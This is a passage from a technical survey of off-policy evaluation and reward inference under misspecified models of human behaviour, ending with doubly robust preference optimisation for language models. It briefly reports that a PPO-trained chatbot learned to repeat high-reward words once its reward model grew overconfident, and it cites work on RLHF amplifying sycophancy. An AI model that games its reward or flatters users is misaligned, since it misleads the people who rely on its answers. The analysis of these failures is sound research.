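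Suppose an unchanged application has a 20% chance of approval. Paying off some debt takes one unit of effort and raises the chance to 50%, while paying off more takes three units and raises it to 70%. An applicant who pays off some debt must have an $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3. A new policy lowers the chance for paying off some debt to 35% and leaves the other two unchanged. The same applicant would then pay off more debt if $\alpha$ is below 0.167, and otherwise do nothing. The bank can't tell which from the applicant's old choice, so it needs to know how $\alpha$ is distributed.

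Vo and colleagues assume that the logarithm of $\alpha$ has a normal distribution, with a mean that depends on the original application and the same variance for everyone. They fit this distribution to the observed ranges by maximum likelihood and use the fitted distribution as their response model. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the model is right and the options vary enough.

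The value estimate then has the usual two parts:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\sum_{x,a,x',a'}\hat p_\pi(x,a,x',a')\,\hat r(x',a')+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\hat p_\pi(a_i,x'_i,a'_i\mid x_i)}{\hat p_{\pi_0}(a_i,x'_i,a'_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(x'_i,a'_i)\big).$$

Here $a$ is the first decision, $x'$ the final application, $a'$ the final decision and $\pi_0$ the bank's old policy. The bank knows its own decision probabilities, but it needs the response model to calculate how likely each applicant was to move from $x$ to $x'$. The response model is therefore used in both the predictions and the weights.

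Vo and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value if there is overlap or the reward model converges to the truth. In both cases, the response model must also converge to the truth. Their double robustness therefore covers errors in the reward model, as long as the weights are sound, but not errors in the response model.

Suppose an applicant who adapts brings the bank an average profit of 100 and one who does not brings 20. The response model predicts that half of applicants would adapt under the new policy, but only a fifth would. Even with a perfect reward model, the estimated average profit is 60 instead of the true 36. The reward model's residuals average zero, so the correction does not remove this error, however many applications the bank has.

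In simulations with 1,000 to 11,000 applicants, the new estimator approached the true value despite limited overlap, when weighting alone failed, and despite a misspecified reward model, when the direct method failed. When the researchers deliberately used wrong parameters for the distribution of $\alpha$, the estimates were wrong. A second test gave similar results with German credit data, expanded from 1,000 real records to about 200,000 artificial ones. The researchers simulated the responses in both tests, so neither shows whether real applicants weigh effort against approval in this way.

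Another test included 1,000 people who picked a random application instead of one of the suggested changes. The bias shrank as the sample grew, but the number of such people stayed at 1,000, so their share fell. If a fixed share of applicants behaved this way, which seems more likely in practice, more data would not remove the bias.

The method also assumes that first applications are honest. This may stop being true when refused applicants tell their friends what the bank suggested, because new applicants may then adapt before they first apply. Finally, the method assumes that a changed application indicates the same risk as an unchanged one with the same contents. Someone who pays off a card with money from a relative may be a worse risk than someone who never had the debt. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation can change the relationship between applications and outcomes, but leave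 the problem mostly to future work.

### When a wrong response model is still useful

Even a wrong model of how people respond may lead to a better policy than no model. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study predictions that change the data they are meant to predict, as a credit score does when people adapt to it. A model-free approach assumes nothing about the response and tries different rules on live cases, adjusting them to the results, but it learns extremely slowly. The *plug-in* approach fits a model of the response, which may be misspecified, and picks the rule that would be best if the model were true. Lin and Zrnic conclude that the plug-in approach can work far better than the model-free one, as long as the misspecification is not too extreme.

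The bank in the example estimates that its new policy will earn 60 per applicant, but the true figure is 36. The bank will be right to switch if its current policy earns 30, but will lose 14 per applicant by switching if that policy earns 50. As with a reward model, errors do harm only when they change the ranking of the policies. The case for the plug-in approach is strongest when the bank can run only a few live trials.

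### Applicants who compete with one another

Vo and colleagues treat each applicant separately, but when places are limited, one person's best response depends on what the others do. Suppose a college has 30 places for 100 applicants and in the past admitted those who scored at least 70. If 20 more applicants study hard enough to reach 70, the college has to raise the cut-off, and some of those 20 will still be rejected. Next year's applicants will respond to the new cut-off. A response model that was right for a cut-off of 70 may therefore be wrong as soon as everyone acts on that cut-off.

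Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, simulated a decision-maker who could accept only 30% of applicants, and compared three ways of learning a policy. A *capacity-aware* learner respects the limit but uses data from a randomised trial, in which applicants had no reason to adapt. A *strategy-aware* learner also accounts for people adapting to the policy, and a *competition-aware* learner accounts for the effect of that adaptation on the acceptance cut-off as well. In all ten runs, the competition-aware learner found the policy with the highest value once applicants' behaviour and the cut-off had settled. The strategy-aware learner also did relatively well, because it accounted for the direct effect of people knowing the policy.

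The capacity-aware learner shows a limit of randomised data. When a trial allocates places by lottery, nobody gains by improving an application, so the data contain no information about how people will adapt to a rule that rewards improvement. The Dane County trial did not have this limit, because judges saw the same kind of advice that they would see later.

### Which response errors each approach tolerates

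| Approach | Tolerates | Does not tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised recommendation as the action (Zhou; Ben-Michael and colleagues) | Any error in the response model | Responses that change after the trial |
| Bounds on the response to new advice (Zhou) | Any response within the assumed limits | Responses outside those limits |
| One choice to follow or ignore the algorithm throughout (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet) | A wrong compliance rate, when choosing the advice | Compliance that varies from step to step |
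| Doubly robust estimate with adapting applicants (Vo and colleagues) | No lasting error in the response model | A wrong cost distribution or changes outside the suggested options |
| Plug-in optimisation (Lin and Zrnic) | Moderate errors, when choosing a policy | Extreme misspecification |
| Strategy-aware learning (Sahoo and Wager) | People adapting to the policy | A cut-off that moves as others adapt |

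A hospital can often avoid having to model how doctors respond to advice by randomising which cases come with it, and it can repeat the trial once doctors are used to the system. A bank whose applicants compete or share information can't learn enough by randomising one applicant at a time. It would have to try the new rule on a whole town, long enough for people there to adapt, and compare the results with those in towns that kept the old rule.

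## Inferring the reward from human choices when the model of the chooser is wrong

The methods described so far use a recorded reward, such as a hospital's creatinine measurements or a bank's profits. When the records contain only people's actions, or their preferences between two answers from a language model, the analyst has to infer the reward with a choice model.

The doubly robust correction does not work here because its residual $r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)$ requires a reward $r_i$ that comes from outside the reward model. Suppose that doctors keep the diuretic dose high for 80% of severe patients only because the previous shift ordered it. Cutting the dose would be better, but nobody records what happens to the patients. An analyst who assumes that doctors choose what works best will wrongly infer a higher reward for keeping the dose high. The behaviour model has the correct probability,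 80%, but the analyst can compare the reward model's predictions only with rewards inferred from the same choices, so every residual is zero. The bias is therefore the reward model's whole error $\Delta$ instead of the product $\Delta\delta$, and an accurate behaviour model cannot reduce it.

A correction can still help with other errors. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan and Bibaut (2025) derive estimates and confidence intervals for quantities that depend on an inferred reward. Their correction reduces the error caused by imperfect estimates of how often people take each action and what each action leads to, but it assumes that the choice model is correct.

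### The noisily rational chooser

The usual choice model assumes that people tend to pick the better option and make fewer mistakes when a mistake would cost more. Such a chooser is *noisily rational*, or *Boltzmann-rational*, and takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{\beta r(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta r(x,a')}}.$$

$\beta$ is the *rationality parameter*. A person with $\beta$ equal to zero chooses at random, and they almost always take the best action when $\beta$ is very high. For a sequence of decisions, the model uses the total reward that the action can lead to instead of $r$.

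With two options, this becomes the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952, the standard choice model for training language models on preferences. The probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_0$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)]}},$$

where the scale of $r$ now includes $\beta$. If 75% of people prefer the first answer, its reward is higher by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

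Only differences between rewards matter here, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer changes nothing. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that fixing the reward of one reference action removes this ambiguity. The reward is more ambiguous when people make sequences of decisions. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even an analyst with the right choice model can recover the reward only up to a *potential*, which works like a bonus that the person gets on entering a situation and loses on leaving it. Such a bonus doesn't change which policy is best in the same environment, but it can if the analyst uses the reward in a different one.

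### Preferences that go round in a circle

Suppose people compare three answers, with each pair compared equally often. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the data unchanged, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Each prediction is ten percentage points off, and collecting more comparisons would not reduce the error.

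Sampling pairs unequally makes the error worse. If people compare only A with B and B with C, the model fits their choices perfectly, with a gap of 0.41 between neighbouring scores. It then predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, but C actually wins 60% of the time. The inferred reward therefore depends on which pairs the analyst showed people.

Such cycles can arise even when every individual is consistent. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Rawat points out more generally that pooling comparisons from different people does not recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting score also reflects how the analyst sampled and combined their judgements.

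When no set of scores fits, an analyst can still use the scores whose differences come closest to the observed log-odds. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines Bradley–Terry scores this way, which gives them a clear meaning even when the model is wrong. In the cycle, the log-odds cancel and the scores are again equal. Well-defined scores can still mislead, as a constructed example in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows. It has four answers, *a* to *d*, in which *b* beats *d* 98% of the time, *d* beats *c* 94% of the time and *c* beats *b* 64% of the time. On average, the log-odds favour the pair *a* and *b* over the pair *c* and *d*, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives *c* and *d* the higher average reward.

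### Can a small error in the choice model ruin the reward?

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from people's actions, using a model of how they choose. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate that model has to be. They first proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale and any assumed choice model, there is a true chooser whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, and for whom each recorded action is the single most likely one, but the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

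In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. An unknown parameter $\theta$ determines the reward, which is highest near 0 when $\theta$ is close to 0 and near 1 when $\theta$ is close to 1. The analyst sees the person choose 1 once and infers that $\theta$ is about 1. But $\theta$ is actually almost 0, and people with such a $\theta$ find numbers extremely close to 1 a billion times more attractive. This range is so narrow that they still hardly ever pick from it, so the assumed model is nearly right overall.

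The quirk has to sit exactly where the recorded action is, and Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. They therefore looked for a condition that rules it out. *Strong log-concavity* means that, as a function of the reward parameters, the log-probability of each action has one peak and curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. Under this condition, and if only one reward fits the data best, they prove that

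$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{true chooser}\,\|\,\text{assumed chooser})\big].$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, $\hat\theta$ is the inferred one, and KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly the assumed probabilities predict the person's choices. With unlimited data, the assumed model at the true reward fits the choices worse than the person's true choice probabilities do, by exactly the KL divergence. No reward can make the assumed model fit better than those true probabilities, so moving to the inferred reward improves the fit by at most the KL divergence. Log-concavity means that a reward at distance $D$ from the best-fitting one fits worse by at least $cD^2/2$, so a small divergence implies a small distance between the true and inferred rewards.

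For example, suppose one option is better by 1.10. The assumed model then predicts that a person will pick it 75% of the time, but she picks it 80% of the time. The analyst therefore infers a gap of 1.39, which gives a squared error of 0.083. The divergence is 0.0070 and $c$ is 0.16 over this range, so the bound is 0.088.

Log-concavity can fail without a contrived setup. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If a person goes up, $\theta$ could be in either range, and someone using a slightly wrong model of that person could infer the wrong one.

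They also tested simulated people with deliberately added biases. In three grids, a person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, and had a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. Some people underestimated this chance, while others cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft landing game, the analyst inferred the position of the landing pad from the actions of pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning. In all these tests, small differences between the assumed and the actual behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward.

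To get real data, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then mixed this imitation policy with a near-optimal one in different proportions and used each mixture as the choice model. The reward error shrank as the share of the imitation policy grew. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because each increase in that share moved the choice model directly towards the imitation of the players. Correcting one bias while missing another might not reduce the error so steadily. The tests also had only one unknown number to infer.

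Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by a multiple of the person's error about the effects of actions. With five possible moves, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in the grids, that multiple is 75,000, so the bound gives little reassurance that the divergence is small.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in a choice model do not change the conclusions, given unlimited data. They distinguish recovering the best policy from recovering the correct ranking of all policies. Besides noisy rationality, they study a model in which people always act optimally and the *maximum causal entropy* model, in which people maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. For a single decision, this last model is the same as noisy rationality.

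| Assumed chooser | How the actual chooser differs | What the analyst can still recover |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | A different $\beta$, the same in all situations | The ranking of all policies |
| Noisily rational | Mistakes follow another pattern, but the best action is always the most frequent | The best policy |
| Noisily rational | The best action is sometimes not the most frequent | No guarantee |
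| Maximum causal entropy | A different weight on the bonus for variety | The ranking of all policies |
| Always optimal | Any difference | No guarantee |
| Any of the three | A different discount factor, or different beliefs about what actions lead to | No guarantee |

The doctors who follow the previous shift's orders fall under the third row, because their most frequent action is not the best one.

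Identifying the best policy may not be enough when practical limits rule it out. Suppose people pick at random in a fifth of comparisons and otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model. They still choose the better answer more often than the worse one, but an analyst who assumes they always follow the model will infer a reward gap of 2.05 when the true gap is 4, and 0.78 when it is 1. Suppose also that a style rule improves one answer by 4 and makes three others worse by 1 each. The rule raises the total reward by 1, but the inferred rewards imply a loss of 0.28. The analyst can still choose the better version of each answer separately, but will wrongly reject the rule if it has to be accepted or rejected as a whole.

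For a wrong $\beta$ to be harmless, the true $\beta$ must also be the same in every comparison. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B on an easy comparison with $\beta=1$, and 73% prefer C to B on a confusing one with $\beta=0.5$. The true reward gaps are 1 and 2, so C is better than A, but an analyst who assumes a single $\beta$ gives A and C the same score.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had expected in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same way. Even if the assumed discount factor is arbitrarily close to the true one, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach at least 0.5, which means they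 are nearly unrelated.

A small difference in the discount factor can change which actions a reward favours if the reward includes a potential. Suppose the reward includes a gain of 9,500 for entering some situation and a loss of 10,000 for leaving it the next day. With a discount factor of 0.95, these cancel and have no effect on how the person acts. With a factor of 0.96, their discounted sum is −100, which may outweigh everything else in the reward. With larger amounts, an even smaller difference in the discount factor would have the same effect.

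They also show that no choice model that changes smoothly with the reward is robust to small changes in behaviour. For example, a person who picks A over B 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to one who does so 49.9% of the time, but the inferred rewards rank A and B in opposite orders.

These results seem to contradict those of Hong and colleagues, but the two pairs of theorems rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits best, which excludes cancelling gains and losses, and they measure the distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate fairly object that rewards with nearly the same parameters can rank policies in opposite orders, that several rewards usually fit equally well, and that log-concavity is an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues mostly left unexamined. However, a wrong ranking does little harm if the person really is almost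 indifferent, but it may do a lot if their choices are close to random only because the comparison is difficult. Skalse and Abate also acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may remove some of their counterexamples, though the analyst would have to be sure that the true reward is among those left.

### Telling values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an analyst cannot learn both the choice model and the reward from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns that reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward.

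A doctor who cuts the dose for mild patients and keeps it the same for severe ones may be choosing sensibly because she wants her patients to recover. She may also care about nothing and follow a fixed routine, or value only doing exactly what she does. She may even want her patients to get worse and always pick the action that serves this aim least. All four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her in more situations would not show which one is right. Someone who acts on the wrong explanation could do almost as much harm as possible.

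Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The fixed routine with no values is close to the simplest explanation, because it adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the explanation that the doctor wants to do harm and always fails is about as simple as the explanation that the doctor means well. A sensible account of human values should take a longer program, since it has to specify people's biases in detail. For example, it would have to explain why *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their argument that sensible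 accounts are complex is informal. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language.

They call their result "no reason for despair". People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The assumption that people usually serve their own aims better than chance would alone rule out the doctor who always fails. No record of behaviour can prove this assumption, but few people would reject it. Asking people what they want still requires such assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour and somebody has to decide whether to believe it.

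Economists also reply that part of what the analyst wants to infer is sometimes already known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a serving player whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. Because the reward is known, an analyst can use the player's choices to study the player's beliefs instead. Without further restrictions, behaviour doesn't determine rewards, beliefs and discounting together. But the paper cites a 2021 result that some predictions about behaviour under changed conditions are the same for every combination of the three that fits the data, so an analyst who needs only such a prediction doesn't have to determine what the person values.

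### The case for better models of people

If a more accurate model of human choice reduces errors in the inferred reward, it is worth using psychology to improve the model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review models that allow for people's tendency to overvalue the near future or avoid risk. They cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong choice models caused large reward errors and more accurate ones reduced them. According to Hong and colleagues, the same work found that a person with a known bias can be more informative than one who acts perfectly. This is plausible because perfect choices show only which option is best. If people make worse mistakes less often, the frequency of their mistakes also shows how much better that option is. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases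 from data but met significant practical difficulties.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes using a lower $\beta$ for comparisons where a cognitive bias is likely, instead of one value for all. This helps when some comparisons are easy and others confusing, but it can't correct a consistent preference for the worse answer, because lowering $\beta$ only makes the modelled chooser less consistent. If 60% of people prefer the worse of two answers because it is longer, a reward fitted to those comparisons will rank that answer higher for any positive $\beta$.

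*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning which actions work best. If the analyst assumes only that these people's average loss from wrong choices approaches zero over time, the analyst can infer the preferred action in each situation but nothing general about the others. Assuming noisy rationality lets the analyst bound the error in the inferred reward, but a learner who fit that model perfectly would already know the value of every action.

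People may also act on mistaken beliefs about their situation. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that errors in the modelled beliefs add a term to the reward error, on top of the usual sampling error. Collecting more comparisons reduces the sampling error but does not correct a wrong model of beliefs.

### Learning a policy without inferring a reward

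The simplest alternative to inferring a reward is to imitate people. A system that copies a hospital's doctors needs no theory of why they act as they do, but it also copies their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a reward is more useful when a system has to outperform people or work in a new environment.

Other methods keep the idea of a reward but drop the assumption about how it produces choices. The curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference is the *link function*, which the Bradley–Terry model assumes to be logistic. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, leaves it unknown. He looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those that stay close to the reference policy, the language model that produced the answers. With the usual measure of closeness, the best policy is

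$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how closely it must stay. Taking logarithms shows that $\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the reward divided by $\lambda$, plus a number that is the same for all answers to a question. The difference between two answers in this quantity therefore determines how often people prefer one to the other, through some increasing curve. Kallus searches for the policy whose differences best predict the preferences, and fits the curve at the same time. If people choose at random in a fifth of comparisons, the fitted curve can level off at 10% and 90% instead of distorting the rewards.

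In one of his three methods, a small error in the fitted curve has only a second-order effect, much as two errors multiply in a doubly robust estimate. His guarantees require that the best policy is among those the analyst can learn and that the same curve applies to every comparison. They also require a single underlying reward, so no curve can reproduce the cycle between A, B and C.

Some methods don't use a reward. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), which itself learns from preferences with an unknown link, describes earlier work that treats the problem as a game and assumes no relation between preferences and rewards. In the cycle, the game's solution is to give each of the three answers a third of the time. This policy wins half its comparisons against any other policy, whereas always giving A would lose to C 60% of the time.

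How often an answer wins comparisons is still only a proxy for how much people value it. If 60% of people slightly prefer one answer and 40% strongly prefer the other, the first wins. A Bradley–Terry score has the same defect because it uses only the 60%, not the strength of the preferences. And if people pick longer answers out of habit, a policy trained to win will write longer answers. The practical advantage of wins is that they are recorded. Doubly robust training on preference labels uses them as the observed outcome, so the correction can again compare predictions with observations.

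## Experiments in training language models from human preferences

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, first to predict text and then to give answers that people prefer. For the second stage, they collect records that each contain a *prompt* (such as a question or a long post to summarise), two answers from a language model, and a person's choice between them. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ the answers, and $z$ a label that equals 1 if the person preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise.

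The prompt is the context and the answer is the action. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which may be one language model or a mixture of several, replaces the doctors. The behaviour model, $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$, now estimates how likely a machine was to write each answer. The label is the part of the record that comes from people, and a *preference model*, $\hat g(x,y,y')$, predicts the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. This model replaces the reward model, which predicted patients' recovery, so a doubly robust correction can now reduce errors in predicting how people choose.

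### How PPO and DPO depend on their models

Both common training methods start from the Bradley–Terry model. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) takes two steps. Developers fit a reward model $\hat r$ to the labels, then adjust the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term penalises moving away from the reference policy, with strength $\lambda$. Without this penalty, the language model may drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Like Kallus's method, it replaces the reward with $\lambda\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but it puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the labels.

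PPO can therefore fail because the fitted reward is wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem while training a chatbot for *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. When their reward model became overconfident, PPO learned to repeat high-reward words. They went back to a reward model trained for only one pass over the data, which had an evaluation accuracy of 72.1%.

DPO avoids that step but relies more on the reference policy, because it uses that policy to define the reward. If the developers supply the wrong reference policy, the language model can express the right reward only if its probabilities exactly offset the error, and a real network may be unable to produce such probabilities. Both methods also go wrong if no set of rewards explains people's choices, as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

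### Estimating how often a new model would win

Xu and colleagues developed *doubly robust preference optimisation* (DRPO), which Xu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The method does not need a reward. Its target is the probability that a person prefers the new policy's answer to the reference policy's:

$$p(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g(x,y,y')\big],$$

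where $g$ is the true preference probability. A policy identical to the reference policy scores 50%. If the Bradley–Terry model is true and the permitted class contains the policy with the highest average reward, that policy also has the highest $p$. The target still makes sense if the model is false.

The direct method lets the new policy write answers to the recorded prompts and asks the preference model how often each would beat the two recorded answers. The weighted method uses only the recorded answers. With $w_a=\pi(y_a\mid x)/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a\mid x)$, it averages

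$$\tfrac12\big[w_1z+w_2(1-z)\big],$$

so a win counts for more if the new policy would give the winning answer more often. The doubly robust estimate averages

$$\tfrac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big]+\tfrac12\,(w_1-w_2)\big(z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big).$$

The last bracket is the observed preference minus the predicted one. If the first answer wins more often than predicted and the new policy favours it, the estimate goes up. The method uses each comparison twice, once from each answer's side, which reduces the noise.

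In an invented example, a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and people prefer A to B 80% of the time. The new policy always gives A. When its answer is compared with one from the reference policy, it wins half the time against A and 80% of the time against B, so its true win probability is 65%. The preference model wrongly predicts that A beats B 60% of the time, and the behaviour model wrongly assigns a 25% probability to the reference policy giving A.

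| Estimated win probability (truth 65%) | Both right | Preference model wrong | Reference policy wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 65% | 55% | 65% | 55% |
| Weighted method | 65% | 65% | 130% | 130% |
| Doubly robust | 65% | 65% | 65% | 75% |

With both models wrong, the doubly robust estimate has the same size of error as the direct estimate, but in the opposite direction. This is the boundary case of the earlier rule, because the estimated probability of A is exactly half the true probability.

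### What the theorems promise

Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true win probability if either the preference model or the reference policy is right. If both approach the truth and the product of their errors shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, no regular estimator is more precise in large samples.

For training, they bound the gap between the win probability of the best available policy and that of the policy DRPO learns. Apart from constant factors, the bound is

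$$\lambda+\sqrt{\frac vn}+\frac vn+\Big\|\frac{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big\|\,\big\|\hat g-g\big\|,$$

where $v$ measures the flexibility of the policy class and the double bars denote a typical error. The last term is again a product. In the ideal case where the Bradley–Terry model is true, Xu and colleagues derive comparable bounds for the older methods. PPO's contains the whole reward error and DPO's the whole error in the reference policy, while DRPO's contains only the product of the two.

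The theorems assume that the two answers in a record are independent draws from the reference policy. Some preference data sets pool answers from several models. If every pair matched a strong model with a weak one, for example, the answers would not be independent draws from the mixture, and the correction would no longer remove all of the preference model's error. The theorems also require both models to be fitted on separate data or with cross-fitting.

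The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the weights have an upper limit. An answer is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If the new policy makes every token of a 100-token answer 10% more likely, the answer's weight is about 13,800. Such an answer resembles a treatment with 100 successive decisions.

Small errors in the estimated reference policy grow in the same way. If it underestimates each token's probability by 1%, its estimate for a 100-token answer is 37% of the true probability. The correction starts to do more harm than good once the estimate falls below half the true probability.

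Large weights can also remove the advantage that DRPO's bound gains over PPO's from containing a product of errors. In the proofs, DRPO's bound multiplies this product by the largest possible weight, $W$, while PPO's multiplies the reward error by only $\sqrt W$. Leaving other constants aside, DRPO's term is therefore smaller only if the typical relative error in the reference policy is below $1/\sqrt W$, which is 1% when weights can reach 10,000. These are upper bounds, so PPO need not do better when the error is larger.

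### Planted errors and clipped weights

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on a task where they knew the true preferences. A language model completed IMDb film reviews from their first five words. A sentiment classifier gave more positive reviews higher rewards, and the researchers used these rewards to draw preference labels from the Bradley–Terry model. They then used DPO to train a policy that beat the reference policy 68.1% of the time.

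The researchers made a wrong version of each model. The wrong preference model gave a random number between 0 and 1 for every comparison, and the wrong reference policy was the language model before it was trained on any film reviews. With a model of 125 million parameters and 500 repetitions, the results matched the theorem. The error was substantially smaller when either model was right than when both were wrong, and it was close to zero with 1,500 comparisons when both were right.

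They repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The next table gives typical errors in the estimated win probability, calculated from their reported mean squared errors.

| Models | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Only preference model wrong | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Only reference policy wrong | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
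| Both wrong | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Having one correct model clearly helps. In the second row, the reference policy is correct, so by the theorem the error should keep falling towards zero, but it levels off at about 13 percentage points.

The likely reason is *clipping*, which keeps the weights within set limits. Xu and colleagues capped the weights at 100 when the reference policy was right and at 40 when it was wrong. A random preference model predicts 50% on average, so if the larger model's true win probability was also near 68%, the direct method would have been about 18 percentage points off, and the clipped correction would have removed only about a third of that error.

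In training, the limits on the weights were much tighter, from 0.04 to 2.5. If the new policy gives an answer 100 times as often as the reference policy, that answer's weight should be 100 but is capped at 2.5, so the correction removes only a fortieth of the preference model's error for that answer. DRPO is therefore close to a doubly robust method while the new policy resembles the reference policy, but it approaches the direct method for the answers on which the two policies differ most.

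Xu and colleagues call their clipping range "fairly casual (and wide)" and acknowledge that large weights may remain a problem even with clipping. Clipping is a sensible choice, because a single weight of 13,800 could dominate a training step. But their theorems are about the unclipped estimator, so the success of a model trained with clipping is not direct evidence for them.

### Training on real preferences

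Xu and colleagues trained models on two public data sets. TL;DR contains long Reddit posts and people's preferences between summaries of them. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data set contains conversations with an assistant and people's preferences between two final replies. One version of DRPO used a Bradley–Terry preference model built on PPO's reward model, and the other used a *general preference model*, which allows circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. For each task, the researchers trained the preference models from the same base model on the same data, so neither version had extra information.

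For the summaries, they started from a public model with about 1 billion parameters and used it as the estimated reference policy. This estimate was wrong because the model's makers had trained it on human-written summaries from a filtered part of the data, so it differed from whatever had written the recorded answers. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, judged which of two summaries was better. Both versions of DRPO substantially outperformed PPO and DPO. The Bradley–Terry version also beat seven other methods, most of them variants of DPO.

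| Competitor | DRPO's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|
| IPO | 98.5% |
| CPO | 90.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% |
| RSO | 69.5% |
| rDPO | 65.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% |
| ORPO | 57.5% |

All seven figures are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 comparisons each. If so, the 57.5% against ORPO has a margin of error of about seven points and is barely distinguishable from a draw.

Xu and colleagues believe that DPO and its variants did worse because they used the wrong reference policy. The table supports this only in part. ORPO, which does not use a reference policy, came closest to DRPO, as one would expect if they were right. But CPO, which replaces the reference policy with a uniform one, lost nine times out of ten. IPO has the same target as DRPO yet lost almost every comparison, and its default settings may explain this better than the reference policy does. A cleaner test would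 be to train every method twice, once with the right reference policy and once with the wrong one.

For the conversations, the researchers trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter reference policy on both the preferred and the rejected replies, so that it imitated all the recorded replies. They suspected that the preference model was the weak point here, because earlier studies had found signs that some labels were reversed. DRPO with the general preference model did best. The Bradley–Terry version beat PPO 57% of the time and was about as good as DPO.

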